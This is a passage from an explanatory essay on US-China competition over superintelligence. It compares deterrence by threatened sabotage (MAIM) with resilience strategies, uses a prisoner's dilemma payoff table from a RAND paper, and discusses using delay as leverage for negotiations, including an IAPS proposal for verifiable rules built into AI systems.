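Governments might take some of these steps even if nobody attacked. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough that an attack would no longer look useful. Mazarr likewise proposes dispersing, hiding and defending AI infrastructure while formally promising not to attack China's. His plan also requires better intelligence and enough investment to avoid falling far behind.

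This is almost the opposite of MAIM, which depends on both sides' projects remaining visible and vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a secretive, heavily protected race would cause panic, and that a state which fortifies its projects while refusing to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions. After the attacks in the Gulf, though, any owner of a large data center has ordinary reasons to protect it. A rival would have to guess whether a new air defense battery was meant to stop Iranian drones or to protect a project aimed at dominance.

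The choice depends mainly on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects a long series of uneven advances, with no single moment when one side gains complete control, and he sees little sign that either government expects one. If he is right, neither country has much reason to start a war. In reply to similar arguments, Hendrycks and Khoja say that automated research could quickly turn a lead of a few months into a huge advantage. Resilience would then protect whichever country was about to win, and its rivals would have to act before that protection was complete.

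### Delay as a bargaining chip

Even a delay too short to reverse a lead might give governments time to negotiate. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* helps explain why they would need that time. It models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by breaking an agreement even though both would be better off if both kept it. The payoffs below are invented, with the American one first in each pair.

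| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States and China each gain a point by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage and end up with two points each instead of the three they would get if both held back. In the usual textbook version, repeating the game can help because each side can punish cheating later. With these payoffs, the threat of permanent sabotage can deter both sides from cheating if each round has at least a 50 percent chance of being followed by another. That threat does not deter a country that expects to win for good in the next round. The RAND paper finds that powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option of striking first all make the competition less stable.

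The threat of a strike may be more useful in negotiations than the strike itself. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that the power to hurt is most useful when a state can still choose not to use it. A threat can also slow a rival without an attack. If it persuaded the rival in the standard example to disperse its data centers, and dispersal cut its speed by 10 percent, the rival would finish in month 13.3 instead of month 12. This 1.3-month delay is over a third of the 3.3-month delay from destroying 90 percent of its compute while construction continued, and there would be no strike to retaliate against.

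Whether a few months would be enough depends on what the governments wanted to agree on. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline about eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Their first agreements to limit nuclear arsenals took two and a half years of talks, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took about 20 months from the interim agreement. A three-month delay might be enough to agree on a temporary pause or an emergency channel. A treaty with inspections would take longer, unless diplomats had prepared most of it beforehand.

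In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans rather than AI should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement did not require the United States or China to accept inspectors or give up computing power, as stopping an AI race would.

An attacker that wanted to negotiate would have to limit its own AI work. IAPS reasons that Washington would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while expanding its own, but might accept a slowdown that applied to both countries. China would therefore lose much of its bargaining power if it used the delay to overtake the United States, but offering to stop would mean giving up its chance to come first.

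The United States would have to offer something too, because China would fear what the United States might later do with superintelligence. IAPS suggests giving American AI systems a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments and requiring them to block any attempt to build a system without that rule. China would then need a way to check that the systems had the rule.
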